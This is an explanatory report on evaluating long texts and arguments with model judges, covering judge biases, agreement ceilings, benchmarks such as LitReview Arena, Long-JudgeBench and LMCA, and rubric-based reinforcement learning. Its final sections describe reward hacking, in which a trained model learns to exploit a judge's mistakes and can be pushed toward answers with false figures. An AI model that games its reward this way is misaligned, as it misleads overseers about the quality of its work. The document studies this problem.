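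The evaluator writes a prompt with the original request, the texts to judge, the criteria and the answer format. The judge can score one text, choose between two, or rank several. For LitReview Arena, Zhao and colleagues gave the judge the same five questions and four possible answers as the experts, and allowed no other output.

The prompt can also give the judge a rubric, a reference (such as an expert's report on the same question), or both. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared these prompts with one that only asked for a verdict.

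*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends judging each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and recording a tie if the verdicts contradict each other. It also advises using several judges and making each one explain its reasons before it decides.

A judge's verdict may change from one run to the next, because models usually choose their words partly at random. The evaluator can take the majority verdict of several runs or, as Chen and colleagues did, set the model's "temperature" to 0, which removes most of the randomness. Neither method corrects a mistake that the judge makes every time. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) similarly notes that using several judges and reversing the order does not remove a bias that all the judges share.

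### Known biases

Some judges choose between two texts largely by position. Chen and colleagues swapped the order of pairs of long texts and counted how often a judge contradicted itself by choosing the same position both times. A judge choosing at random would do this half the time. On creative writing, the rate was 10.6% for Kimi K2.6 and 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini. On medical systematic reviews, the rates ranged from 21.1% to 55.6%.

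Judging each pair in both orders reveals this bias and cancels it on average, but a consistent judge can still be wrong. Kimi K2.6 agreed with the experts on only 56% of the creative-writing pairs.

Length may also influence model judges. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* had models and people rate the verbosity of texts. The models' ratings correlated with text length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's. People apparently considered whether the words were needed, while the models responded mostly to how many there were. These ratings measure verbosity, not quality, but a judge that mistakes length for verbosity may also mistake it for thoroughness.

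In a case described by Chen and colleagues, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose molecules might point in any direction. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long (roughly 9,000 English words) but spent only a few sentences on the direction problem. The judge gave it 9.26, and the human score was 5.87.

A judge can also prefer shorter texts, which *BiasScope* (2026) includes in its definition of length bias. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a GPT-4o judge scored four deep research agents. Google's agent wrote the longest reports and had the second-best average on the four specific qualities, but got the lowest mark for overall quality. Fan and colleagues suspect that the judge penalised the reports' length. It is better to set a length limit before the systems write. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* instead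 suggests cutting texts to a fixed length before judging, but this would remove the conclusions of the longer reviews.

Model judges notice citations but pay little attention to whether they point to the right sources. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) altered the citations in answers to ResearchQA questions and measured how much less often four model judges preferred the altered answer. Three kinds of alteration reduced the preference by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Shuffling the titles and web addresses of the sources reduced it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and for two of the judges the change was not statistically significant. Unlike the models, human judges in the same study strongly penalised mismatched citations.

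It is therefore better to check citations separately, giving the judge the cited source. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) does this. It asks the judge narrow factual questions instead of questions about overall quality, and uses human review to calibrate the judge.

Finally, model judges tend to favour text written by models, especially their own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls the second tendency self-preference, and *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) adds that a judge may favour a whole family of models. *BiasScope* also lists a bias in which judges treat the same text differently if it carries a well-known model's name. The evaluator should therefore hide names from model judges too and, if possible, use a judge from a developer whose systems are not in the comparison. Hiding names does not remove the effect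 of style, which seems to have been the larger problem in LitReview Arena.

### The best score a judge can get

A judge that agrees with experts 68% of the time may be poor or nearly perfect, depending on how often the experts are right.

Suppose that one of two reviews really is better, and that each expert independently picks it with probability p. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong:

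> chance that two experts agree = p² + (1 − p)²

If two experts each independently pick the better review 70% of the time, they agree 58% of the time, because both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. A perfect judge always picks the better review, so it agrees with an expert whenever the expert is right, which is 70% of the time. No judge can be expected to do better than this. The ceiling rises to 84% if the evaluator compares the judge with the majority of five such experts, because the majority is right that often.

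The calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that all experts agree on 16% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. Two experts still agree 58% of the time (16% plus half of 84%), but the best possible judge also agrees with any one expert only 58% of the time. If experts agree on 58% of pairs, the ceiling is therefore between 58% and 70%.

*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) found almost exactly these figures. The texts were reports written by an automated research system, not literature reviews, but they were similarly long and technical. Fifty people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI, recruited online, each compared one pair of reports, with five people judging each of the ten pairs. Two people judging the same pair agreed 58% of the time. The model judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with individual people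 68% of the time and with the majority on eight of the ten pairs.

If the pairs were equally hard, a judge that agreed with 68% of individual verdicts would be right about 95% of the time. That would be impressive, but ten pairs are too few to establish it. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%. At 54%, the judge would be right only 60% of the time, which is worse than a single expert. The upper end, 80%, is above the ceiling. Artiles and colleagues conclude that the judge tracks the expert consensus more closely than a typical individual expert does, but their data are also consistent with a mediocre judge.

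The experts and the judge may also make the same errors. If both overrate polished writing, they will agree with each other more often than they are right, and no calculation based on their agreement can detect this.

### LitReview Arena's judge

Zhao and colleagues had Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, judge 500 comparisons from LitReview Arena once each. They also measured how often it agreed with a second model judge, DeepSeek-V3.2. The ceilings in the table are the highest values consistent with the agreement between experts.

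| | Judge and expert agree | Two experts agree | Ceiling | Two model judges agree | Rank correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 58.6% | 83.3% | 91% | 78.3% | 0.552 |
| Claim support | 55.4% | 55.6% | 67% | 74.7% | 0.442 |
| Structure | 59.8% | 63.9% | 76% | 74.7% | 0.467 |
| Research suggestions | 62.0% | 55.6% | 67% | 73.9% | 0.430 |
| Overall utility | 60.6% | 86.1% | 92% | 74.7% | 0.467 |

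The ceilings are rough because the experts could also answer "tie" or "both bad", which gave the judge half a point whatever its verdict, and because the agreement between experts may be based on as few as 36 pairs.

The two model judges agreed with each other far more often than Qwen3-235B agreed with the experts. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to preferences that models share, such as for fluent prose and tidy formatting. This is a good explanation for overall utility, because the experts agreed with one another 86.1% of the time, much more often than Qwen3-235B agreed with them.

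The evidence that judges share a bias is less convincing for research suggestions, where the experts agreed with one another only 55.6% of the time, less often than the judge agreed with them (62.0%). Noise in the experts' verdicts could produce the same pattern without any shared bias, because two flawless judges would always agree with each other but would agree with these experts at most about 67% of the time. On claim support, the judge agreed with an expert about as often as another expert did.

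Zhao and colleagues also conclude that the judge does moderately well on coverage but is unreliable on questions that require synthesis. Their rank correlations tend to support this, although they are based on only ten entries. But compared with the ceilings, the judge's two worst results are coverage and overall utility. The coverage result makes some sense, because a judge that sees only the two drafts has no list of the papers they should have cited.

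On overall utility, the experts' votes put the human drafts first, with a rating of 1668.8. The judge's votes put them eighth of the ten entries, with a rating of 310, ahead of only GLM 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.2's drafts got 2490 from the judge. Taken literally, that gap of 2,180 points means the judge would choose a human draft over one by GPT-5.2 about once in 280,000 comparisons. Ratings become this extreme when one side loses nearly every time, so the exact figures mean little, but the judge clearly rated the human drafts poorly.

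That one misplacement accounts for most of the disagreement. Without the human drafts, the two published rankings of the nine AI systems have a rank correlation of 0.97. With the drafts included, the published ratings give 0.64, not the reported 0.467, which may be based on an expert ranking calculated from only the 500 sampled comparisons. A developer could therefore use even this judge to find the best of nine quite different systems, but not to find out whether any of them wrote as well as a person. The judge favoured its own model family only slightly, ranking both Qwen systems one place higher among the nine than the experts did.

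Zhao and colleagues think that the judge treated model-like fluency as quality. This is plausible, but the human drafts may also have differed in length or formatting. An evaluator could test the explanation by having a model rewrite the human drafts in its own style without changing their content. A sharp rise in their ratings would mean that the judge was responding to style.

### What LitJudge adds

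Zhao and colleagues then built LitJudge, which uses the same model but gives it more to go on. Before each comparison, the judge sees up to three examples of each of the following:

- *Comparisons of similarly structured drafts,* to help it judge structure. The software takes each draft's headings and opening sentences, works out how its paragraphs relate to one another, and looks for earlier drafts with a similar pattern.
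- *Comparisons on similar topics,* to help it judge coverage and claim support.
- *Research gaps from human-written drafts,* to show what a good suggestion looks like. The software chooses gaps that are relevant to the topic but different from one another.

Each example comparison includes both drafts and the experts' verdicts on all five questions. The next table shows the rank correlations with experts, including those from a test in which the judge received the same number of randomly chosen examples.

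| | Coverage | Claim support | Structure | Research suggestions | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B alone | 0.552 | 0.442 | 0.467 | 0.430 | 0.467 |
| With random examples | 0.484 | 0.554 | 0.583 | 0.737 | 0.634 |
| LitJudge | 0.576 | 0.673 | 0.649 | 0.842 | 0.792 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 0.673 | 0.370 | 0.721 | 0.766 | 0.770 |
| LitJudge with GPT-5.4 | 0.855 | 0.867 | 0.830 | 0.879 | 0.952 |
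| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 0.779 | 0.609 | 0.704 | 0.758 | 0.809 |
| LitJudge with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.818 | 0.855 | 0.842 | 0.900 | 0.976 |

For overall utility, the correlation rises from 0.467 without examples to 0.792 with matched ones. Random examples raise it to 0.634, which is about half of the gain. For research suggestions, random examples produce about three quarters of the gain. An evaluator without the software to match examples can therefore still get much of the benefit by pasting in a few comparisons that experts have already judged.

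She may gain as much by choosing a better model. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.770 and 0.809 with no examples, so the figure of 0.467 is specific to Qwen3-235B. LitJudge improved both further. It helped Llama 4 Maverick much less, raising its correlation on overall utility only from 0.636 to 0.673.

It is unclear what LitJudge learned. Moving the human drafts from eighth place to first, with no other change, would raise the correlation between the published rankings from 0.64 to 0.98. The judge might achieve this by learning to weigh structure and gaps as experts do. But human drafts usually win in its examples, and the gaps it is given as examples all come from human drafts, so it may only have learned to recognise human writing and prefer it. Such a judge would fail on a bad review written by a person. A good test would be to have it compare human-written reviews that experts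 have already ranked.

The gains are also all in ranking systems. Zhao and colleagues call LitJudge's alignment comparable to the consistency between experts, but the first is a correlation across ten entries and the second is the share of single comparisons on which two experts agree. Because a judge's errors average out over many comparisons, it can rank ten systems correctly and still often pick the wrong draft in a given pair. Zhao and colleagues sensibly recommend LitJudge for development and for sorting drafts initially, not as a replacement for expert review, and they warn that it could reinforce the style and topics that experts already favour.

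### Long-JudgeBench

Chen and colleagues built Long-JudgeBench to test whether model judges can handle long documents. Its texts average 9,250 tokens, while those in most earlier tests of judges averaged under 450. The benchmark combines six sets of expert judgments on research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, long chains of reasoning, and medical reviews.

Across 32 combinations of eight judges and four prompt versions, the judges matched the experts' verdicts 56.4% of the time on average. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, matched them 67.4% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that judges are only slightly better than guessing between two texts. That is a little harsh, because a judge also had to match the experts' ties exactly, and texts that were too long for a judge or that it refused to score counted as errors.

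For literature reviews, the results on scientific surveys are more relevant than the average. People ranked the 164 surveys, which cover 41 topics, separately for structure and for content. The table shows how often five of the judges agreed with people on which of two surveys had the better structure.

| Judge | Bare prompt | With rubric | With reference | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 71% | 80% | 82% | 50% |
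| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71% | 63% | 80% | 71% |
| GLM-5.1 | 69% | 73% | 81% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 65% | 74% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 72% | 31% | 15% |

The better judges did fairly well here, so the low average partly reflects harder material, such as medical reviews. With a rubric, seven of the eight judges did better on structure, but all eight did worse on content. Adding a rubric to a reference usually worked less well than the reference alone, possibly because some prompts became too long. GPT-5.2 scored 15%, which is so far below chance that it may often have failed to return a usable verdict.

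On average across the six datasets, references helped more than rubrics. But about three quarters of the gain from references came from the reasoning dataset, where the judge only had to decide whether a final answer was correct and the reference contained the correct answer. On the other datasets with references, the gain averaged about two percentage points. A survey has no final answer to check, so a reference will probably help less with surveys than it did on the reasoning dataset. Han and colleagues' expert guidance, which tells the judge what to look for on a topic, seems more promising.

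Reasoning before the verdict did not reliably help either. Qwen3-32B matched the experts' verdicts 57.6% of the time without its thinking mode and 52.5% with it. Newer judges may do better, but the only safe way to choose a judge and a prompt is to test several on texts that experts have already judged.

### Weaker ways to check a judge

A rank correlation across systems is a suitable test of a model judge if the developer only wants to know which system is best. If she wants to use the judge on individual reviews, she needs to know how often it agrees with experts about them, and how often the experts agree with one another.

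Fan and colleagues had three experts score 120 reports from 0 to 4, then adjusted the judge's prompts by hand until its scores were close to the experts'. The judge's quality scores still differed from the experts' by an average of 0.72 points. This is more than the largest gap in overall quality between the four commercial agents they then compared, which was 0.61 points, though they call the 0.72-point difference small. Averaging over the 100 reports from each agent would remove most of the judge's random error, but not a consistent bias for or against one agent.

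They also had experts rank three reports for each of the 120 queries, and found that the judge's rankings matched the experts' 61.11% of the time. This probably means that the judge put 220 of the 360 reports in the same place as the experts did, because 61.11% of 120 complete rankings isn't a whole number. Guessing would give 33%. Fan and colleagues had adjusted the prompts on these same queries, so the judge might do worse on new ones.

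The highest figure comes from the easiest test. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) use model judges to compare their deep research agent, DualGraph, with other systems. To check one judge, they showed five people its scores and reasoning for ten reports, covering 254 rubric criteria, and asked whether each score was "reasonable" or "unreasonable". Of the 1,270 verdicts, 1,238 (97.5%) were "reasonable".

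This shows that the judge's output was rarely absurd. But if a report deserves a 7, most people will also accept a 6 or an 8 as reasonable, especially after reading a fluent justification. A judge could therefore get every score approved and still rank two similar systems in the wrong order. The annotators also didn't have to choose a score before seeing the judge's, so they may have anchored on it.

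The test would be much more informative if the annotators scored each criterion before seeing the judge's score. If that takes too long, the evaluator could secretly change some of the judge's scores by two or three points, rewrite the reasons to match, and count how many of the altered scores the annotators reject. If they approve most of them, their approval of the real scores is little evidence that those scores are right.

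## Having models rate arguments

A critique of a single argument takes only a few minutes to read, and experts have rated more than a thousand such critiques for LMCA, so researchers can test model judges more thoroughly on these than on whole reviews. They give a model the position, the critique and the rating instructions, then compare its ratings with the experts'. How they compare the ratings affects which model ranks highest.

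### The weighted pairwise ranking error

Cooper and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model can tell which of two critiques of the same position is better. Their *weighted pairwise ranking error* uses only the overall ratings. For each pair of critiques of the same position, the loss is

- 0 if the model and the expert put the critiques in the same order
- the difference between the expert's two ratings if the model reverses the order
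- half that difference if the model rates the two equally.

The error for a position is the average loss over its pairs, and the error for the dataset is the average error over its positions. Suppose an expert rates three critiques, A, B and C, at 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and a model rates them at 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7.

| Pair | Expert's difference | Model's order | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | Same as the expert's | 0 |
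| A and C | 0.6 | Tie | 0.3 |
| B and C | 0.1 | Reversed | 0.1 |

The error is (0 + 0.3 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.13. A judge that guessed would score 0.2 on average, half the mean difference, so this one is somewhat better than chance. Without the weights it would look no better than a coin, with one pair right, one tied and one wrong. The weights make it cheap to reverse B and C, which is sensible because a gap of 0.1 may only be noise in the expert's ratings. Failing to separate a good critique from a bad one costs three times as much. (Anyone who reproduces the measure should know that the formula printed in the paper takes the loss for a tie from the model's ratings, which would always make it zero. The paper's own example uses the expert's ratings, as here.)

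The measure doesn't detect whether a judge's ratings are too high or too low overall. It also requires at least two critiques per position, which excluded the 163 of 442 positions in the 2025 dataset that had only one.

### Why mean squared error misleads

A more familiar measure is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the model's ratings and the expert's. It rewards a judge for keeping its ratings near the middle of the scale. If every expert rating is either 0 or 1 and a judge picks the right one 80% of the time, its mean squared error is 0.20. If it gives 0.17 instead of 0 and 0.83 instead of 1, the error falls to 0.16, although its ratings are no more informative about the critiques. A judge that is right only 60% of the time gains even more from hedging, since its error falls from 0.40 to 0.25 if it rates everything 0.5.

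This happened with real models. Cooper and colleagues found that only a few frontier models had a lower squared error than they would have had by giving every critique the dataset's average rating, a bit over 0.3. A constant rating can't be used to choose between two critiques, so the pairwise ranking error counts every pair as a tie, which scores the same as guessing.

Squared error also depends heavily on the rating a model would give a critique without reading it. Suppose two models understand none of the critiques, and one rates them all about 0.3 while the other rates them all about 0.6. The first will have a much lower error only because most critiques in LMCA are weak.

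The weighted loss described earlier, which covers all seven ratings, has this second problem too. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a clearly lower pairwise ranking error than GPT-5 nano (0.118 versus 0.152) but a clearly higher weighted loss (0.375 versus 0.312). Gemini probably ordered the critiques better but rated them too high or too low, though the difference could also come from the ratings that only the weighted loss includes.

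An evaluator should therefore choose a measure that suits how the judge will be used. If the judge has to pick the best of five objections, only their order matters. If it has to decide whether an objection is good enough to publish, its rating of 0.9 must mean roughly what an expert means by 0.9, and the evaluator will need to recalibrate it on some critiques that experts have already rated.

### How models did in 2025

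The 2025 paper on LMCA covers 951 rated critiques. The ranking used 856 pairs from 255 positions and compared the models with one expert, Emery Cooper.

| Judge | Pairwise ranking error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | ±0.016 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 | ±0.018 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | ±0.017 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | ±0.017 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | ±0.024 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 | ±0.024 |
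| Random ratings | 0.173 | ±0.016 |

GPT-5's error of 0.080 is nearly a quarter of the maximum, and does not mean that it got 8% of the pairs wrong. Random ratings get half the maximum error, so a judge that reversed every pair would score about 0.35. The margins of error are also too wide to rank the top three.

Newer and larger models generally judged arguments better than older and smaller ones from the same company. Cooper and colleagues had worried that newer models might be worse. Developers train chatbots to please their users, which could make them too generous to bad arguments, and safety training could make them reluctant to question accepted ideas.

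More surprisingly, extended reasoning hardly helped. Many recent models can work through a problem at length before they answer, and developers train this ability mostly on mathematics and programming. Cooper and colleagues compared ten models with and without extended reasoning. The error fell for six models, rose for three and stayed the same for one, never changing by more than 0.015. Their best guess is that training on problems with checkable answers doesn't carry over to conceptual ones.

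That may be right, but the comparison doesn't show that reasoning is useless to a judge. The prompt told all the models to think step by step, so even those without extended reasoning could write out some thoughts first. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports a small test from 2026 that compared reasoning with something closer to no reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.065 when it gave only a number and 0.050 when it reasoned first. Cooper and colleagues also found that showing models a few rated examples made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of their mistakes.

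### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues combined LMCA with two other benchmarks into the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA counts for 60% of the score. ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's opinions are consistent, and DTBench, which tests its understanding of decision theory, count for 20% each. A model that guesses at random scores 0, and the highest possible score is 100.

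No model should expect to reach 100, because noise in the experts' ratings limits even a perfect judge to about 85 on LMCA. The other two benchmarks have ceilings of 100 or very close to it, so the ceiling of the index is

> 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1 points. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues update the index as developers release new models, so the lead may not last long. They loosely estimate from the trend that scores on LMCA will begin to approach its ceiling around August 2027.

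The overall score averages uneven results. On DTBench, another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, answered 98% of the questions correctly. Guessing gets 40%, so 98% is about 97 on a scale where guessing scores 0. If Opus 5 did equally well, DTBench contributed about 19 of its 73.6 points, and it averaged about 68 on the other two benchmarks, weighted as in the index, against a combined ceiling of about 89. In that case, models have further to go in judging arguments than a comparison of 73.6 with 91 suggests.

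The 2026 scores aren't comparable with the 2025 errors. The index uses the larger version of LMCA, with 1,461 critiques instead of 951, and scores models by the correlation with experts' ratings described earlier, not by the pairwise ranking error. The correlation includes positions with only one critique and compares critiques of different positions. A judge that orders the critiques of each position correctly will still lose points if one position's critiques are better than another's and its ratings don't reflect that.

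Results on even earlier versions of the dataset deserve less weight. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the post announcing an early release, describes the dataset as "half-baked" but also as the best available of its kind.

### What ACCoRD and DTBench measure

ACCoRD tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, so it doesn't need an answer key. Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance that current chatbots are conscious and, in a separate conversation, a 40% chance that they are conscious and can also suffer. We can tell that at least one estimate is wrong without knowing anything about chatbot consciousness, because two claims can't be more likely to be true together than either one is alone.

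The full benchmark has close to 14,000 such constraints, of 18 types. Some, like the example, concern probabilities, and others concern the order in which a model ranks several options. Models wrote the constraints and an automated procedure checked them, but only the 567 that Cooper and colleagues also checked count towards the index.

Inconsistent answers to a set of questions are a good reason to distrust a model's reasoning about them, but trusting the reasoning because the answers are consistent is much less justified. A model that is certain chatbots are conscious and can suffer passes the test above, as does a model that is certain they are not conscious, even though they can't both be right.

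Forecasting provides some evidence that consistency alone can do little for accuracy, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) changed GPT-5.1's forecasts as little as possible until they obeyed a set of rules, such as that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. This made the forecasts perfectly consistent but barely improved their accuracy, measured by the Brier score (the mean squared difference between the forecasts and what happened). The adjustment can never worsen that score, because what actually happens always obeys the rules, so such a small improvement is close to the worst possible result.

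DTBench covers problems in which someone can predict an agent's decision, or in which the agent interacts with near copies of itself. The best known is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor puts $1,000 in a transparent box. She also puts $1 million in an opaque box, but only if she predicted that you would take the opaque box alone. You may take the opaque box or both boxes. Evidential decision theorists recommend taking only the opaque box, because people who do so nearly always find the million in it. Causal decision theorists recommend taking both, because the prediction is already made and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way.

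The question of which theory is right is conceptual, but many other questions about the problem have definite answers. For example, if the predictor is right 99% of the time, how much do people who take both boxes get on average? They always get the $1,000 and find the million 1% of the time, so the answer is $11,000. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions with correct answers, most of them written by Caspar Oesterheld and all checked by a second expert. It has another 130 questions about attitudes, such as whether to take one box or both. Epoch AI notes that these have no objectively correct answers and don't count towards the score.

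The attitude questions are useful for other purposes, such as checking whether training has changed a model's opinions. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models to avoid risk and then checked whether anything else about them had changed. All four agreed with evidential decision theory somewhat less often than before, and three agreed with causal decision theory more often. Dhoot and colleagues thought this suited a cautious agent, but a change in the models' opinions doesn't show that they reasoned better or worse.

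Neither benchmark involves reading or writing an essay. A model could answer every DTBench question correctly and still write a poor defence of causal decision theory, by ignoring the best objection to it or by changing what it means by "rational" halfway through. It could also report consistent probabilities about consciousness and give bad reasons for all of them. High scores on these two benchmarks suggest that a model has abilities that good conceptual analysis requires, so both belong in an index of reasoning. But an evaluator choosing a model to judge arguments should look at the LMCA score separately, because 40% of the index doesn't measure that skill.

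Even LMCA tests only how well models judge critiques. Cooper and colleagues hope to add a measure of how well models write them.

### Training a judge on the experts' ratings

A developer who wants a better judge can train one on the experts' ratings. But the experts recorded numbers and few comments, so a model has little written reasoning to imitate, and writing good reasoning takes experts much longer than giving a rating. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a workaround tried on the model Qwen 3.6-27B.

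The researchers prompt the model to rate a critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning first. Before a language model writes a word or digit, it assigns a probability to every possible next one, and the researchers calculate the rating from these probabilities. If the model gives 6 a probability of 20%, 7 a probability of 50% and 8 a probability of 30%, the rating is the weighted average, 7.1. The same critique always gets the same rating, so there is no need to average several runs. Qwen's pairwise ranking error was only slightly higher with this method (0.108) than when it reasoned first and the researchers averaged three runs (0.100).

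They then trained the model to put most of its probability on digits near the expert's rating, with less on digits further away. If they had trained only the average, the model could have responded to a critique that deserved a middling rating by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9, which has the right average but makes no sense as an opinion. Spreading the target over neighbouring digits also means that training penalizes near misses only slightly, which is reasonable since the experts are unsure of their own ratings.

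The researchers split the critiques into a training set and a test set in five ways and trained a separate judge on each split. All five judges did better than the untrained model on their test sets. They closed about half of the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8, and often did as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each judge went through its training set three times, and the researchers also tried twelve passes on one of the splits.

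| Pairwise ranking error on the test set | Untrained | 3 passes | 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin translations | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

Twelve passes over the training data halved the error, even though that judge learned from only 262 critiques instead of 343 because the researchers had set some aside to monitor the training. This is encouraging for anyone with a small budget for experts, but the result comes from only one of five splits of the data, and the other four might have improved less.

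### What the trained judge learned

Most of the gain came from recognising bad critiques. One test set contained 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower.

| | Critiques | Untrained model's mean rating | Rated 0.9 or more before training | Rated 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human-written | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained model rated both groups of critiques far too highly, especially the model-written ones. The difference between 29% and 10% is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but with so few critiques, the true gap could be anywhere from about 5 to 35 percentage points.

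The researchers offer the two explanations mentioned earlier, that the model-written critiques have a fluent style and that model judges selected them. They consider the selection fairly weak, and nobody chose the critiques to fool Qwen in particular. Both explanations could be true, and the data don't distinguish between them.

If style was the problem, training may only have taught the judge to penalise the way models write. To test this, the researchers had the judge rate rewritten versions of the critiques. It kept its advantage over the untrained model, so it hadn't just memorised the wording of its training set. The result was less clear for the Mandarin translations, where the trained judge did worse than the untrained model on two of the five divisions. Judging by the table above, longer training may fix this.

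However, the researchers acknowledge that a judge can rely on superficial features that survive a rewrite. Length may be one of them, since a long critique usually stays long when paraphrased or translated. Cooper and colleagues warn that the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong, so a judge could do well on LMCA by favouring long critiques. The untrained model also gave rewritten critiques almost the same ratings as the originals. Either the critiques' wording had never influenced the model much, or the rewrites kept the features that influenced it.

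A better test would be to take critiques that the experts rated very weak, rewrite the human-written ones in a model's style and the model-written ones in a person's style, and see whether the high ratings depend on the style or the argument. The researchers could also match strong and weak critiques for length.

For now, this judge looks most useful for discarding bad critiques before an expert reads the rest. The published results provide much less evidence about whether it can distinguish good critiques from excellent ones.

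### Scoring a newly written critique

So far the judges have rated critiques that experts had already rated. To find out how well a model argues, an evaluator needs ratings of critiques that it has only just written. Cooper and colleagues describe a method that needs no new expert work:

1. Take a position for which experts have already rated, say, three critiques.
2. Ask the model under test for a fourth.
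3. Give a second model the rubric, the three old critiques and their ratings, and ask it to rate the new one.

The derivation of "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" from Aunt Dahlia's beliefs shows why the old ratings should help. Without them, Claude Opus 4 gave 0.9 to the mistaken critique that finds an "ought" in the first premise. An expert gave this critique 0, and gave 1 to the critique that finds the "ought" in the second premise. Those ratings show the judge where the argument goes wrong, so it will probably detect the same mistake if a new critique repeats it in other words. The ratings also give some indication of how the experts interpreted the position, which is useful when its main conclusion is ambiguous.

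Cooper and colleagues say that this produces "fairly accurate ratings", but they give no figure. The accuracy probably varies. Some positions in LMCA have only bad critiques, so the judge would see no example of a good one. The old ratings also help less if the new critique makes a point that no old critique made, which is especially likely when a strong model writes it. Since the new critique is always model-written, a judge that overrates fluent prose will overrate the model under test.

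An evaluator can partly check a judge model with little effort by hiding the expert's rating of one old critique, showing the judge the other rated critiques, and comparing its rating with the expert's. She should repeat this for many positions and compare the ratings' values as well as their order, because a score for a model's arguments is only meaningful if the judge's 0.7 is close to an expert's 0.7. She should also have an expert rate a few dozen of the new critiques without seeing the judge's ratings, since a judge that does well on old critiques may still do badly on arguments from a model stronger than any in the dataset.

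## When models are trained on the scores

A judge that slightly overrates reviews with many headings does little harm when it ranks ten finished systems. But if a developer trains a model to raise that judge's score, the model learns to write more headings. It learns whatever raises the score, including how to exploit the judge's mistakes and the rubric's omissions. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the score keeps rising but the quality of the work does not.

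### From rubric to reward

Developers train models on rubric scores by reinforcement learning, which repeats a short cycle:

1. Someone, usually another model, writes a rubric with weighted items for each question.
2. The model in training writes several answers to the same question.
3. A model judge decides which items each answer meets, and a program works out the weighted share. This is the answer's reward.
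4. The program subtracts the group's average reward, divides by the standard deviation, and adjusts the model so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely.

The three invented reviews of text reminders scored 0.22, 0.33 and 1. After step 4 their rewards are −0.86, −0.54 and +1.40, so the model moves towards the review that explained the conflicting trials. If the model never writes that review, the one that misreported Adler's result gets +1 and the accurate list of studies gets −1. Before training, the badly chosen penalty only put these two reviews in a debatable order, but now it pushes the model towards the one with a false figure.

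*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubric scores as the training reward on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The best version beat training on a judge's plain mark out of ten by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Both gains are relative. The 7% is easier to trust, because GPT-4o-mini, the judge used in training, also graded the HealthBench answers.

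A smaller HealthBench experiment shows where the gain came from. Training on a judge's plain marks gave a score of 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge saw a reference answer, and to 32.0% when it used a rubric that a model had written without a reference answer. A rubric written from a reference answer gave the highest score, 35.9%, about the same as the physicians' rubrics (34.8%).

### DR Tulu

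In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) revised the rubric during training. Before training, software searches the web for each question, and a model writes permanent rubric items from the results. At each training step, a model compares the latest answers and adds up to five items covering strengths the rubric misses or faults that have appeared. The program then drops added items on which all answers score the same and keeps those on which scores differ most.

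The researchers started from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and first trained it to imitate GPT-5's searches and answers.

| | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model with search | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| After imitating GPT-5 | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
| After rubric training | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
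| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |

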